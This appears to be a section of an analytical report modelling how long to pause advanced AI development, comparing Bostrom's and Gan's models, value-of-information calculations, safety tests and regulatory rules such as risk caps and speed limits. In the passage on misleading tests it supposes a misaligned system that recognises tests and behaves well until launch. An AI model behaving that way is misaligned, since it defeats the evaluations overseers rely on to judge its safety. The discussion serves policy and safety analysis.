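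The best pause is longer if early safety research may not apply to the real system. If AGI arrives after ten years of research at 10 percent a year, the best pause at an initial risk of 50 percent is one year. If all that research were useless for the real system, the planner would start the second phase with the full 50 percent risk, and Bostrom's figures for that position give a pause of about four years. He believes early researchers are at a disadvantage because they don't know which algorithms and architectures AGI will use, but he models this as slower progress, not as progress that can later be lost.

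The simple stopping rule also fails when research speeds up. Suppose that research removes 2 percent of the risk a year for three years, perhaps because AI systems are not yet good enough to help, and 25 percent a year after that. If the initial risk is 50 percent, a planner who looked only at the current speed would launch at once, because the risk is already below the 53.7 percent threshold for slow research. Launching at once gives 700 expected years, while waiting 9.3 years gives 1,033. A planner who was sure of the speed-up should be willing to wait through about twenty years of slow research to reach it, so the value of a pause can depend on progress that doesn't appear until late in the pause. But it is hard to be that sure, and people who want to extend a pause can always promise that research is about to speed up.

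### The value of one more month

In these calculations AI is dangerous only at the moment of launch. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan lets danger build up throughout development and asks at each point whether one more month of standing still would reduce the total. The net value of a month's pause starting at time t is

v(t) = m · A(t) − w(t)

Here A(t) is the total hazard over the rest of development, and m is the knowledge gained in a month, scaled so that it roughly equals the fraction by which that knowledge reduces all later hazard. The last term, w(t), is the current model's state hazard, which remains even when development stops. Pausing for a month therefore reduces the remaining hazard by roughly a fraction m but adds one month of exposure to w(t). The formula assumes that after the pause the lab follows the same development path, at the same pace, as it would have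 without the pause.

Gan's scenario covers the 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything. Its inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the chance of catastrophe over those months at 75 percent. That corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. Safety research removes 8.3 percent of later hazard a month, so m is 0.086, and the first model is fairly harmless, with a w of 0.00235. At the start, a month is therefore worth

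0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235 ≈ 0.117

and a pause of δ months lowers the total hazard by v · (1 − e^(−mδ))/m. For twelve months this comes to 0.875. The remaining hazard is 0.511, which means a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. (That is not a discovery about pauses, since Gan chose the monthly 8.3 percent so that a year's pause would give the AI Futures Project's figure of 40 percent.)

The value of pausing for a month falls as development proceeds and becomes negative at month 15.9. By then, the current model is dangerous to keep running, and new knowledge can prevent less of the remaining hazard. If the lab moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety research, it learns 2.16 times as fast, and pausing remains worthwhile until month 16.7.

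The formula is more useful for deciding when to pause than for how long. Knowledge gained during a pause reduces the hazard still ahead and the hazard of standing still in the same proportion, so v shrinks but never changes sign. If the first month of a pause is worth taking, so is every later one. Gan proves that, within this class of pauses, the best length is either zero or the longest the deadline allows. In the scenario, that is twelve months, because a rival would then catch up.

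Counting ordinary deaths would limit the length of the pause. Suppose the catastrophe kills everyone, and people die during the pause at the reference rate of 2.5 percent a year, or about 0.2 percent a month. Then the best pause at the start of Gan's scenario is about 47 months, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to roughly 5 percent. This is much longer than most of Bostrom's pauses, mainly because hazard in Gan's basic scenario keeps falling by 8.3 percent a month, or 64 percent a year, while Bostrom assumes research that fast for less than four months. If hazard fell on Bostrom's schedule instead (70 percent a year for 0.3 years, then 25 percent a year), a year's pause would leave a 55 percent chance of catastrophe rather than 40 percent.

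### Learning first or learning later

Gan also considers what happens if safety research becomes more productive as models improve, or if its findings become less useful for stronger models. The basic scenario assumes that neither happens, so what researchers learn from the first model protects every later model in full. In the alternatives, productivity triples by the end of development, early knowledge loses half its value by then, or both. In each case, Gan asks when the lab should start a twelve-month pause in which it moves its capability research into safety. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent.

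| Research productivity at the end | Early knowledge that survives | Best month to start | Fall in risk, starting at once | Fall in risk, best start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as at the start | 100% | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | 100% | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Same as at the start | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Three times as high | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

Learning first is best, or tied for best, unless later research is more productive and early knowledge also fades. If the knowledge lasts, even tripled productivity doesn't justify any delay. A year of research at the start already removes about 89 percent of all later hazard, so a more productive year later could improve only on the remaining 11 percent, and the lab would have no protection in the meantime.

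Delaying the pause helps more when half of what the lab learns at the start fades by the time the final system is built. By month 9.2, the AI has covered only about 18 percent of the distance to that system, and roughly a twentieth of the total danger has passed. Research is then about 22 percent more productive than at the start, and less of what the lab learns fades before the final system. Pausing at that point therefore leaves about 39 percent more useful knowledge at the end than pausing at the start.

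One of the two conditions can be enough when development is slower. When Gan assumes that development takes 36 months instead of 18, learning first is still best if knowledge lasts and productivity is constant, but fading knowledge alone moves the best start to month 21.3. Slower development has a long, fairly safe early stretch, so waiting adds less risk.

Losing half of early knowledge reduces the benefit of a pause by about 12 to 16 points of risk reduction, whereas starting at the wrong time lowers it by at most three. For a planner who can pause for a year, whether safety research carries over to stronger systems therefore matters more than whether the pause starts in exactly the right month.

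Bostrom's model favors pausing once AGI exists, while Gan's favors pausing near the start of development in most cases. Part of the disagreement is over how much research speeds up. In continuous terms, Bostrom's windfall is between 11 and 23 times as fast as research in his first phase, while productivity in Gan's model only triples. The rest is over the risk while the lab holds a finished system. Bostrom counts only ordinary deaths during that time. In Gan's scenario, running the final model with only the protection a full-speed lab would have built carries an over 40 percent chance of catastrophe in the first month. A late pause like Bostrom's therefore needs a system that researchers can contain while they study it.

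## How much is it worth to wait for better information?

Researchers who hold back a finished AI system to study it can make it safer and also learn how safe it is. The pause lengths calculated so far reflect only the first benefit, because they are fixed in advance. A planner who looks at the evidence before deciding can do better, but the gain varies greatly from case to case.

### Keeping the choice open

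Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the basic argument for waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered a planner who is unsure whether to develop a natural area. Development is irreversible, but a planner who leaves the area alone can still develop it later. If evidence about the area's value is on its way, a planner who only compares the average benefits of the two options will develop too often, even without any aversion to risk. Claude Henry reached the same result independently that year. Economists call the benefit of being able to respond to later evidence option value. An irreversible act destroys this value, so the planner should subtract it from the benefit of acting.

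Launching a superintelligence that kills everyone can't be undone. In the earlier case, alignment needs either one year of work or thirty, with equal odds. A planner who expects to learn nothing gets 684 expected years of life by launching after the first year and 682 by waiting until the thirtieth. If researchers instead find out at the end of the first year which case they are in, the planner can launch at once in the easy case, which gives 1,366 years, and wait until the thirtieth year in the hard case, which gives 682. The average is 1,024 years.

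The value of information is the difference between these results:

value of information = average of the best result after each possible finding − best result with no findings

Here it is 1,024 − 684, or 340 years of life, a gain of 50 percent. The truth is also worth waiting for if it comes out later than the first year:

| Year in which the truth comes out | Expected years of life if the planner waits for it | Confidence in the easy case needed to launch in year one instead |
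| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1,008 | 95% |
| 5 | 961 | 84% |
| 10 | 891 | 72% |
| 20 | 774 | 58% |
| Never | 684 (best fixed pause) | 50% |

The last column shows how option value affects the decision. A planner who will never learn more should launch in year one if the easy case is 50 percent likely. If the truth will be known a year later, the planner should be 95 percent sure of the easy case before launching early. The required confidence falls the longer the evidence takes to arrive, because waiting is also irreversible for the people who die in the meantime.

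Better information also improves the fifteen-year compromise, which did badly as a fixed pause. If the difficulty of alignment becomes known in year fifteen, the same wait gives 829 expected years instead of 494.

Real evidence is rarely conclusive. Suppose researchers get a signal at year one that is right 70 percent of the time. If it points to the easy case, the probability of that case rises to 70 percent, and launching gives 957 years. If it points to the hard case, the probability of the easy case falls to 30 percent, and waiting until year thirty gives 682 years, compared with 411 for launching. The average is about 820 years, so a signal that is wrong 30 percent of the time has 40 percent of the value of a conclusive one.

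The same signal would be worth nothing to a planner who started out 90 percent sure that alignment was easy. Even if the result pointed to the hard case, the easy case would still be 79 percent likely, and launching would still be better. Evidence has value only if some result would change the decision, and a signal would have to be right more than 90 percent of the time to change this planner's decision. People who are confident that alignment is easy, or that it is hard, should therefore expect to gain much less from testing than people who are unsure.

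The gain is also small on the impersonal view. With a background extinction hazard of 0.1 percent a year, waiting thirty years regardless of how hard alignment is gives humanity a 97 percent chance of a good future. Learning how hard it is at year one raises that to 98.5 percent. Early evidence mainly spares people an unnecessary wait, which matters little on the impersonal view.

### Bostrom's safety tests

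Bostrom extends his model, in which research advances quickly at first and then slows, to include evidence. When a deployable AGI first exists, its risk is equally likely to be at any of his seven levels, from 1 to 99 percent, and research lowers it on the same schedule whatever the starting level.

Each time research has cut the risk by another 20 percent, researchers run a test. A system with risk r fails the test with probability r and passes with probability 1 − r. Bostrom ties the tests to progress rather than to the calendar because he regards inventing informative tests as part of safety research. As a result, the tests soon become rare. In the earlier scenario, where research is fast for 1.3 years, moderate for five and then very slow, they come after about 2 months, 7 months, 1.7 years, 6 years and 17 years.

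After each test the planner updates by Bayes' rule. That means multiplying the probability of each risk level by the chance that a system at that level would have produced the result, and then rescaling:

πᵢ′ = πᵢ · (1 − rᵢ)/Z after a pass

πᵢ′ = πᵢ · rᵢ/Z after a fail

Here πᵢ is the probability that the system started at risk level i, rᵢ is the risk that such a system has now, and Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to one. At the first test, every level has fallen by a fifth:

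| Initial risk | Risk at the first test | Probability before the test | After a pass | After a fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.8% | 14% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 4% | 14% | 23% | 1% |
| 20% | 16% | 14% | 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 40% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 80% | 64% | 14% | 9% | 23% |
| 95% | 76% | 14% | 6% | 27% |
| 99% | 79% | 14% | 5% | 28% |
| **Average risk of a launch** | | 40% | 24% | 64% |

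The system has a 60 percent chance of passing. A pass lowers the average risk from 40 percent to 24, and a failure raises it to 64. After a second test, the average risk is 13 percent if the system has passed both and 56 percent if it has failed both. A single pass still leaves about one chance in five that the system started at one of the three worst levels. As Bostrom says, tests like these cannot reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one but are better at picking out the clearly terrible systems.

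Bostrom then calculates the launch rule backwards from the last date in the model, in steps of about 18 days. At each date, for every belief the planner might hold, he compares the value of launching now with the average value of waiting one more step, including what the planner would learn from any test due in that step, and keeps the better option. (Computer scientists call this kind of problem a partially observed Markov decision process.) The resulting policy specifies whether to launch or wait after any history of passes and fails.

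Consider one step of the calculation, using the reference lifespans and no discounting. Suppose the system has passed its first test and failed its second, and 1.3 years have gone by, so research is about to slow from 25 to 5 percent a year. The average risk is 35 percent, and launching now gives 881 expected years. The next test is five months away, and the system has a 66 percent chance of passing. If it passes, the planner should launch at a risk of 31 percent, which gives 931 expected years. If it fails, the best plan is to wait until year 6.3, when research slows again, and that gives 813 expected years. The weighted average is 890, which is more than the 881 from launching now, so the planner should wait for the test.

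Under the resulting policy, a system that passes its first two tests, which happens about half the time, launches after 1.3 years at an 11 percent risk. One that fails both launches after 6.3 years at about 36 percent. Averaged over all possible test results, the planner waits 3.1 years and launches at a risk of 22.5 percent, compared with 1.3 years and 26 percent for the best fixed pause. Expected life rises from 1,002 years to about 1,015, a gain of just over 1 percent.

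### Why the measured gain is small

Bostrom's own results also include the discounting, better life after launch and mild risk aversion that he uses in his models of other pauses. The table shows five of his eight scenarios.

| Research before AGI is deployable | Research in the moderate spell | Average wait, no tests → tests | Average risk at launch, no tests → tests | Gain in expected utility |
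| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5% a year | 3.9 → 5.1 years | 22.9% → 20.6% | 3.6% |
| None | 10% a year | 6.3 → 4.2 years | 15.4% → 16.9% | 3.0% |
| 5 years at 10% a year | 10% a year | 1.5 → 3.0 years | 15.1% → 11.5% | 1.7% |
| 10 years at 5% a year | 5% a year | 1.3 → 2.1 years | 15.7% → 14.8% | 0.4% |
| 20 years at 10% a year | 10% a year | 0.3 → 0.25 years | 4.2% → 4.2% | 0.1% |

Testing lengthens the average wait in four of the eight scenarios and shortens it in the other four. In the second row it also raises the average risk at launch, because the planner can launch much earlier when a system looks safe, and the years of life this saves outweigh the extra risk. Someone who takes the impersonal view might prefer the version without tests.

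A single average doesn't show how much the wait under this policy varies with the system's initial risk. In the first scenario, Bostrom finds an average wait of 1.4 years if that risk is 1 percent, 4.9 years if it is 50 percent and 8.9 years if it is 99 percent. A planner who knew that the risk was 1 percent would launch at once, so the 1.4-year wait is due entirely to not knowing the risk at the start.

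In the first scenario, Bostrom gives 3.9 years as the best fixed pause without tests, but 1.3 years for a system known to have a 50 percent risk. The two should be equal, because the best fixed pause depends only on the average risk, which is 50 percent in both cases. Recalculating with his stated inputs gives 1.3 years for both, and a 3.9-year pause does about 1 percent worse. If the 3.9-year figure is wrong, part of the 3.6 percent gain from testing comes from comparing it with a fixed pause that was not the best one.

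Bostrom attributes the small gains to infrequent and not very sensitive tests and to his other modelling assumptions, and he does not consider their size particularly significant. He adds that real tests may also help researchers decide what to work on. These points are fair, but better tests of the same kind would not help much. In the first scenario, with undiscounted lives, a planner who knew the exact risk level from the start could expect 1,032 years, only 3 percent more than the 1,002 from the best fixed pause. The tests already provide around two-fifths of that gain.

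So the modest result comes mostly from the problem itself and partly from the tests. The figures below give the value of perfect information in several of this report's cases, using the reference lifespans.

| What the planner finds out | Best fixed pause | With perfect information | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether alignment needs 1 year or 30 | 684 years | 1,024 | 50% |
| The moment the system becomes safe (50% initial risk, 10% progress a year) | 910 | 1,270 | 40% |
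| Which of the seven risk levels is true (10% progress a year) | 910 | 1,019 | 12% |
| Which of the seven risk levels is true (fast research, then slow) | 1,002 | 1,032 | 3% |
| Whether research removes 1% or 39% of the risk a year | 924 | 945 | 2% |

The gains at the low end are small because the planner would do nearly the same thing whatever it learned. When research starts fast and then slows sharply, the best pause is 1.3 years or less for four of the seven risk levels and 6.3 years for the other three, and ending the pause at the wrong one of these dates makes the outcome only slightly worse.

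The second and third rows have the same initial risk and rate of progress but differ in how they treat the risk. In Bostrom's model, a 50 percent risk is a property of the system, like the odds of a coin, so even a planner who knows the figure exactly cannot tell whether a launch will go well. The alternative is that the system is already either safe or unsafe, and the 50 percent only measures people's uncertainty about which. Research then makes an unsafe system safe at some unknown date. With a perfect test for when that has happened, the planner would never launch an unsafe system and would wait less than five years on average. Alignment probably involves both kinds of uncertainty. To the extent that it involves the second kind, Bostrom's model understates the value of good evaluation, because passing more tests in his model cannot make a launch safer than the system's risk level allows.

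### Evidence that comes only from use

In Bostrom's model, evidence arrives as research advances, so a pause produces evidence. In other models, evidence depends on time or on the use of AI, and a pause that limits use may also limit what people learn.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that raises economic growth and may turn out to have very harmful uses. They divide the economy into sectors, each of which can adopt the technology at any time. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant rate λ, and a sector that is using the technology when it arrives may be unable to stop. The probability μ that a disaster is coming falls for as long as none has arrived:

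dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In their example, μ starts at 20 percent and a disaster, if there is going to be one, takes 20 years on average. The probability falls to 13 percent after ten quiet years, 8 percent after twenty and 3 percent after forty. If the technology suits every sector equally well, as it does in the example, a sector should adopt it once

Q_N − Q_O > μλη · [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) · Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

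The left side is the extra output now, where Q_N and Q_O are output with the new and old technologies. On the right, μλ is the chance per year of a disaster, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, assumed to be 50 percent. The bracket is the loss to a sector that cannot switch back. It loses the old technology's output and suffers continuing damage equal to δ times the new technology's output. The growth rates g_O and g_N and the discount rate ρ turn both into present values.

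If damage is between one and five times output and the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, full adoption takes about 40 years. With the same inputs, the condition implies that no sector should adopt for roughly the first 18 years. If the technology adds 1.8 points, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a better technology should spread more slowly because its damage grows with its abilities, and because a few years' delay reduces the total only slightly when growth is close to the discount rate.

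In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, waiting to adopt a technology has option value for the whole economy. This relies on the assumption that whether a disaster arrives does not depend on how many sectors use the technology, so waiting loses no information. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They leave to future work the possibility that people learn from early use.

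Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that people learn about a technology's harms only by using it. In his model, people use the technology to some extent x, between 0 and 1, in a first period. If it is harmful, the chance that they find out before the second period is also x. (Gans is a different economist from the Gan whose papers model AI labs. His article appeared in *Economic Policy* in 2025.)

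Suppose each period of full use brings a benefit of 1, plus damage of 4 if the technology is harmful, and the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. Without any learning, society should use the technology if the probability of harm is below 25 percent. If the first period of use reveals whether the technology is harmful, and people can then stop using it, the limit rises to 39 percent. At a 35 percent probability of harm, the first period has an expected loss of 0.4. But there is a 65 percent chance that the technology turns out harmless and brings a benefit worth 0.9 in the second period, an expected gain of 0.585. In this case, delaying use only postpones learning whether the technology is harmful.

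If people cannot stop once they have started, the result depends on what they believed beforehand. At a 20 percent probability of harm, they should start with about 69 percent of full use, where without learning they would have gone straight to full use. At 28 percent, they should start with about 42 percent, where without learning they would not have started. Soon after that, the best choice is not to start. (These limits come from working through the payoffs in the 2024 manuscript. Its printed thresholds are higher, apparently because of slips in the algebra.)

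Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning" and accepts that it suits some products, such as medicines. He thinks it works less well where the harm depends on how people respond. A social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless in a short trial but change behaviour once millions of people use it. Gans writes about harms like misinformation, lost jobs and cyberattacks, and he treats catastrophic risk as a separate concern that arises mainly with AGI.

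That restriction matters because people can learn from use only if they survive it. Suppose, in the example of one year or thirty, that a limited deployment in year one would reveal whether alignment is easy or hard, but has some chance of growing into the full catastrophe if alignment is hard. If that chance is 20 percent, people alive today can expect 956 years, far more than the 684 from the best fixed pause. Any chance below 100 percent leaves them better off than the best fixed pause, because a 100 percent chance is equivalent to an outright launch in year one, which is about as good as a thirty-year wait.

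On the impersonal view, with a 0.1 percent extinction hazard, the trial is worthwhile only if the system's chance of escaping control in the hard case is below about 3 percent. The thirty-year pause loses almost nothing on that view, so a risky trial that might avoid it has very little to gain. Two planners who agree about alignment could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to release a system gradually to learn from it, if one cares mainly about living people and the other about humanity's future.

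### Tests that mislead and results that nobody acts on

Bostrom notes that the value of testing depends crucially on whether decision-makers are willing and able to base the launch on the results. His model assumes they are. If the planner might launch despite a result pointing to the hard case, the arithmetic is the same as for the dangerous trial. With perfect evidence in year one, people alive today can expect 1,024 years if the planner always follows the evidence, 854 if the planner ignores half of the bad results, and 684 if the planner ignores all of them, the same as without the test.

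Ignoring a test's result is harmless only in comparison with launching early. On the impersonal view, the alternative was a fixed thirty-year pause, and replacing it with a promise to obey the evidence makes humanity worse off if the chance of breaking the promise is more than about 3 percent. With a fixed pause, nobody has to make a hard decision in year one, which is a reason to keep it when the people in charge face strong pressure to launch.

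Even people who take the evidence seriously may act on it too late if they bear only part of the damage. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms have the same information as the planner but still adopt too early. In their illustration, a firm counts only the square root of the damage, so a sector that would do damage worth five times its output acts as though the damage were 2.2 times its output. With the model's slower growth rate, that sector switches after about 31 years, while the planner would wait about 43.

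Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, give the release decision to a regulator. Developers hold different beliefs about the risks and the regulator can't observe those beliefs, so a tax on expected harm does not lead to the best outcome. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a trial in a restricted setting, then uses the trial's results to decide whether the developer may release the algorithm or must withdraw it. In their model, no policy does better than this. The regulator must already have the power to order a withdrawal when the trial starts.

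The other assumption is that dangerous systems tend to fail tests. Bostrom sets a system's chance of failing a test equal to its chance of causing a catastrophe, so the most dangerous systems are the most likely to be caught. But a misaligned system that recognises a test could behave well until its developers launch it, and tests could then miss the most dangerous systems.

Suppose that systems at the three worst risk levels pass each test 90 percent of the time, while systems at the other four behave as Bostrom assumes. The test then gives the planner almost no information, since a first pass lowers the average risk only from 40 percent to 39 and a fail raises it only to 45. A planner who knows this loses only the benefit of testing, but one who trusts the test will think that a system with two passes has a risk of 13 percent when the true figure is 31.

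How much the mistake matters depends on how long the planner would otherwise have waited. If research is fast and then slow, the best fixed pause for people alive today is 1.3 years. A system that passes two tests launches on the same date, so the false confidence changes little. On the impersonal view, the planner would have waited 78 years without tests. After five straight passes, in about year 17, this planner would launch, believing the risk had fallen to 4 percent when it was actually 14 percent.

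Bostrom's model also treats each test as independent evidence, which is why passing a second test lowers the average risk all the way from 24 percent to 13 percent. If the second test has the same blind spots as the first and was bound to give the same result, passing it adds no evidence. The risk then falls only to 19 percent, entirely because of the research done between the tests. Ten similar tests may provide little more evidence than one, so the planner needs to know how the tests differ as well as how many the system has passed.

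## Can a pause be planned without a trusted probability distribution?

Every pause length calculated so far depends on assumed probabilities, and a planner who trusts the wrong ones can unknowingly launch a dangerous system. A planner can instead make only guarantees that hold at every alignment difficulty they cannot rule out, which requires a list of possible difficulties but not their probabilities.

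In the earlier case, the initial risk is 50 percent, and research removes either 1 percent or 39 percent of the remaining risk each year. A planner who gives the two speeds equal odds and counts only people alive today should pause for 4.2 years and launch at an average risk of 27 percent. A planner who refuses to give odds might instead promise a launch risk of at most 10 percent. A 3.2-year pause is enough if research is fast, but the promise must also hold if research is slow, which requires a pause of ln(0.5/0.1)/0.01, or 161 years.

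A planner without trusted probabilities can also choose the pause whose worst result is best. Slow research is the worse case for any pause, so this planner acts as though research were slow. For people alive today, that means launching immediately, at a 50 percent risk, which is less cautious than what a planner who averages would do. On the impersonal view, with an extinction hazard of 0.1 percent a year, it means waiting 170 years, compared with 101 for the planner who averages.

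A planner could also choose the pause with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best possible plan. That pause is 3.1 years, and it gives about 29 fewer expected years of life than the best plan, whichever speed is the true one. It is close to the 4.2 years from averaging, and this method also needs no probabilities.

### The proposals behind the promises

Governments are more likely to write commitments into rules than to maximise expected years of life. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 after more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to help make a deliberate pace possible, describes four possible rules. The simplest is a temporary stop, during which companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. A longer-lasting rule sets minimum shares, for example 70 percent of computing power for customers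 and 25 percent for safety research. Companies would have to publish that research, so any company that passed off ordinary AI development as safety work would be giving it away to competitors. Instead of minimum shares, the government could bar companies from using their newest models for AI research, with a lag of perhaps nine months.

The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on risk itself, if governments can make it work. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company is to cause an existential catastrophe over the coming period, and the government would set a limit, for example 1 percent a month. A fixed share of computing power slows development mostly at its early, fairly safe stages, whereas a risk cap would slow it when it is dangerous and reward companies for choosing safer methods. The group also warns that assessors may be inaccurate, companies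 will press them for low estimates, and a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it dislikes.

The 1 percent comes from the worked example behind Gan's scenario. That example has 18 months of full-speed development and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, or around 40 percent under a cap that still keeps the US ahead of China. Nobody has measured these figures. The group gives them "for the sake of example" and describes itself as "highly uncertain about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty".

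### How much learning a cap requires

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a working paper from November 2026, Gan uses that example to ask what a regulator can promise without knowing how productive safety research is. The regulator promises that the chance of catastrophe per month will never exceed a cap c, and that no milestone in AI development will arrive more than a year later than it would at full speed. The year stands for the time a rival would need to catch up.

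A lab in this model divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge S, and the hazard at any moment is

[h(F) + k(F) × pace] · e^(−S)

F is the current model's capability on a scale from 0 to 1, h(F) is its state hazard, and k(F) is the step hazard of each advance. Adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves the danger.

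The shortest time in which a lab can meet the cap follows from comparing the knowledge it needs with the knowledge it can produce. Just before development ends, the final model's state hazard alone must be under the cap:

h(1) · e^(−S) ≤ c, so S ≥ ln[h(1)/c]

The lab learns fastest when all its computing power goes to safety research. Write that rate as a · m, where m is the fastest rate in the scenario and a is productivity relative to the scenario, which nobody knows. After T months, S is at most a · m · T, and so

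T ≥ ln[h(1)/c] / (a · m)

Pausing, slowing down or reordering the work cannot get around this limit, because the lab still has to produce the knowledge and cannot produce it any faster.

In the scenario, the final model's state hazard without any protection is 2.82 a month. The cap for three companies together is 0.0492 a month, a monthly chance of about 4.8 percent. The hazard therefore has to fall by a factor of 57, which requires S to rise by ln 57, or about 4.05. Research at the usual 5 percent share of computing power adds 0.086 to S each month. Putting all computing power into safety multiplies that share by 20, but because returns diminish, S rises only 2.74 times as fast, or 0.236 a month. Reaching the cap therefore takes at least 17.2 months.

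The regulator has 30 months available, made up of 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. The 17.2 months needed at the scenario's productivity fit easily, but the time needed would exceed 30 months if productivity were below 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the scenario's value. A regulator who cannot rule out half the scenario's productivity therefore cannot guarantee both the cap and the deadline under any rule. It would have to allow at least 16 months of delay or raise the cap to at least 0.082 a month.

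### Learning first, then developing

A productivity of 0.57 is necessary but may not be sufficient, since a lab that spends everything on safety never builds the next model. To find a policy that works, Gan considers a lab that puts all its computing power into safety research for a year and leaves its models as they are. The lab then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, exactly a year late.

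This works because computing power keeps growing during the wait. After a year the lab has four times as much, so it can reproduce the old research programme with 12.5 percent of its computing power instead of 50. The other 87.5 percent goes to safety research, which runs at 2.59 times its usual rate while development continues, and none goes to customers until month 30.

The last step of development is the hardest to keep under the cap. At full pace, step hazard there equals state hazard, so the total is twice h(1) and the lab needs one more halving than the minimum calculation allows for, 4.74 instead of 4.05. Its knowledge at that point is

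a × 0.086 × (2.74 × 12 + 2.59 × 18) = 6.84a

which reaches 4.74 when a is 0.69. A regulator who can rule out any lower productivity can promise both the cap and the deadline. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody has either found a rule that works or shown that none exists.

At a productivity of 0.69, this policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan compares that with the 75 percent risk at full speed, but the 75 percent assumes the scenario's higher productivity. By Gan's formulas, full speed at 0.69 carries a risk of about 88 percent. At the higher productivity, the policy's risk is 2 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed.

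The policy costs customers 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two. The five-year loss is small because services grow so fast that the first two years make up only 7 percent of the five-year total. Gan counts the services from full-speed development as though the catastrophe never happened. Weighting them by the probability of avoiding catastrophe would turn the loss into a large gain, since at the scenario's productivity customers could expect roughly three times as much over five years under the slower policy.

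A regulator with better evidence can make the promise while losing fewer services. If it can rule out productivity below the scenario's level, the policy of this kind that loses the fewest services is to learn for 7.5 months and then allocate 21 percent of computing power to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. That reduces services over five years by 4.1 percent.

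The policy depends heavily on knowledge from early models protecting later ones. If half of that knowledge fades by the end of development, the policy of learning first requires a productivity of 1.07, higher than the scenario assumes. The minimum productivity for any rule is then 0.49, so a better rule may exist, but nobody has found one. If full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, the two bounds fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but the five-year cost rises to 43 percent because customers wait 48 of the 60 months.

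The cap also restricts when a pause can start. In the earlier case where productivity triples during development and half of early knowledge fades, the best start for a year's pause was month 9.2. If the lab returns to its usual 5 percent safety share afterwards, no start date for a year's pause keeps the hazard under 0.0492 a month, and an immediate pause would have to last nearly three years to stay under that cap. Under a looser cap of 0.15 a month, the year's pause must start between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, too much of the knowledge fades before the final models arrive, and if it starts later, the hazard has already passed the cap.

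### Keeping the promise is not the same as being safe

A hazard cap of 0.0492 a month over 30 months guarantees only that the total chance of catastrophe stays below 77 percent. At the scenario's productivity, a lab that develops at full speed until the cap forces it to slow down also keeps both promises, but its risk is 64.5 percent, while the lab that learns first keeps them with a risk of 2 percent. A regulator who wants low risk should therefore limit the total hazard over all of development, which Gan notes would bound the probability directly.

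The simpler rules from the AI Futures Project limit the use of computing power without reference to danger, so they produce the same development dates however productive safety research turns out to be, and only the risk varies. Under a cap on danger, the delay varies instead. The lab that slows only when it must delays by 12 months at the scenario's productivity, 33 months at half that productivity and 76 months at a quarter.

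Gan compares the rules by setting each to produce exactly one year of delay. The table shows how many percentage points each rule cuts from the 75 percent risk at full speed.

| Rule | Scenario's productivity | A quarter of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | 58.6 | 15.3 |
| Pause, with research computing moved to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 |
| Pause, with research computing left unused for research | 12.3 | 6.4 |
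| Lag on the models used for AI research | 6.8 | −12.1 |
| Cap, met by slowing only when forced | 10.5 | −24.5 |

Negative entries are increases in risk, caused by spending more months with dangerous models while learning little. The AI Futures Project considers the cap the ideal rule, but this way of meeting it does worst when research is weak. That is partly because Gan makes a simple assumption about how the lab responds, when a lab could meet a cap by investing in safety much earlier. But a company that bears only part of the damage has little reason to invest earlier unless the rule requires it.

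Rules that move computing power into safety research early are the most reliable. Across ten versions of the model, setting minimum shares of computing power for safety research lowers the risk by 15 to 71 points, and the pause with safety research lowers it by 21 to 68. Neither rule requires an estimate of how dangerous the current AI model is, although someone still has to check that the safety research is genuine.

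### A speed limit that follows the evidence

The regulator may also be unsure what the company knows and wants. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that chooses how far to scale up a technology that may turn out to be harmful and cannot be scaled back down. The company learns about the danger by scaling and by waiting, and may know more than the regulator. It also cares more than society does about the gains and less about the losses.

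Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case result of any scheme, including taxes, fixed caps and more elaborate policies, whatever the company has learned and however lopsided its interests are. At each date, the regulator sets the limit at the highest level of the technology it would itself choose on the evidence it has, and lets the company do anything up to that level. The limit changes as evidence arrives, so the policy is conditional rather than a fixed pause.

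An example with invented numbers shows why a limit on expansion works. Suppose each expansion brings society a gain of 1 if the technology is harmless and a loss of 4 if it is harmful, while the company gains 1 or loses 1. Society should expand only if the chance of harm is below 20 percent, but the company will expand at anything up to 50 percent. If the company stops before the limit, it must have learned something that raised its estimate of harm to at least 50 percent, so society would want to stop too. If it expands up to the limit, society gets what the regulator would have chosen anyway. A limit therefore lets the regulator benefit from the company's private knowledge without finding out what it is.

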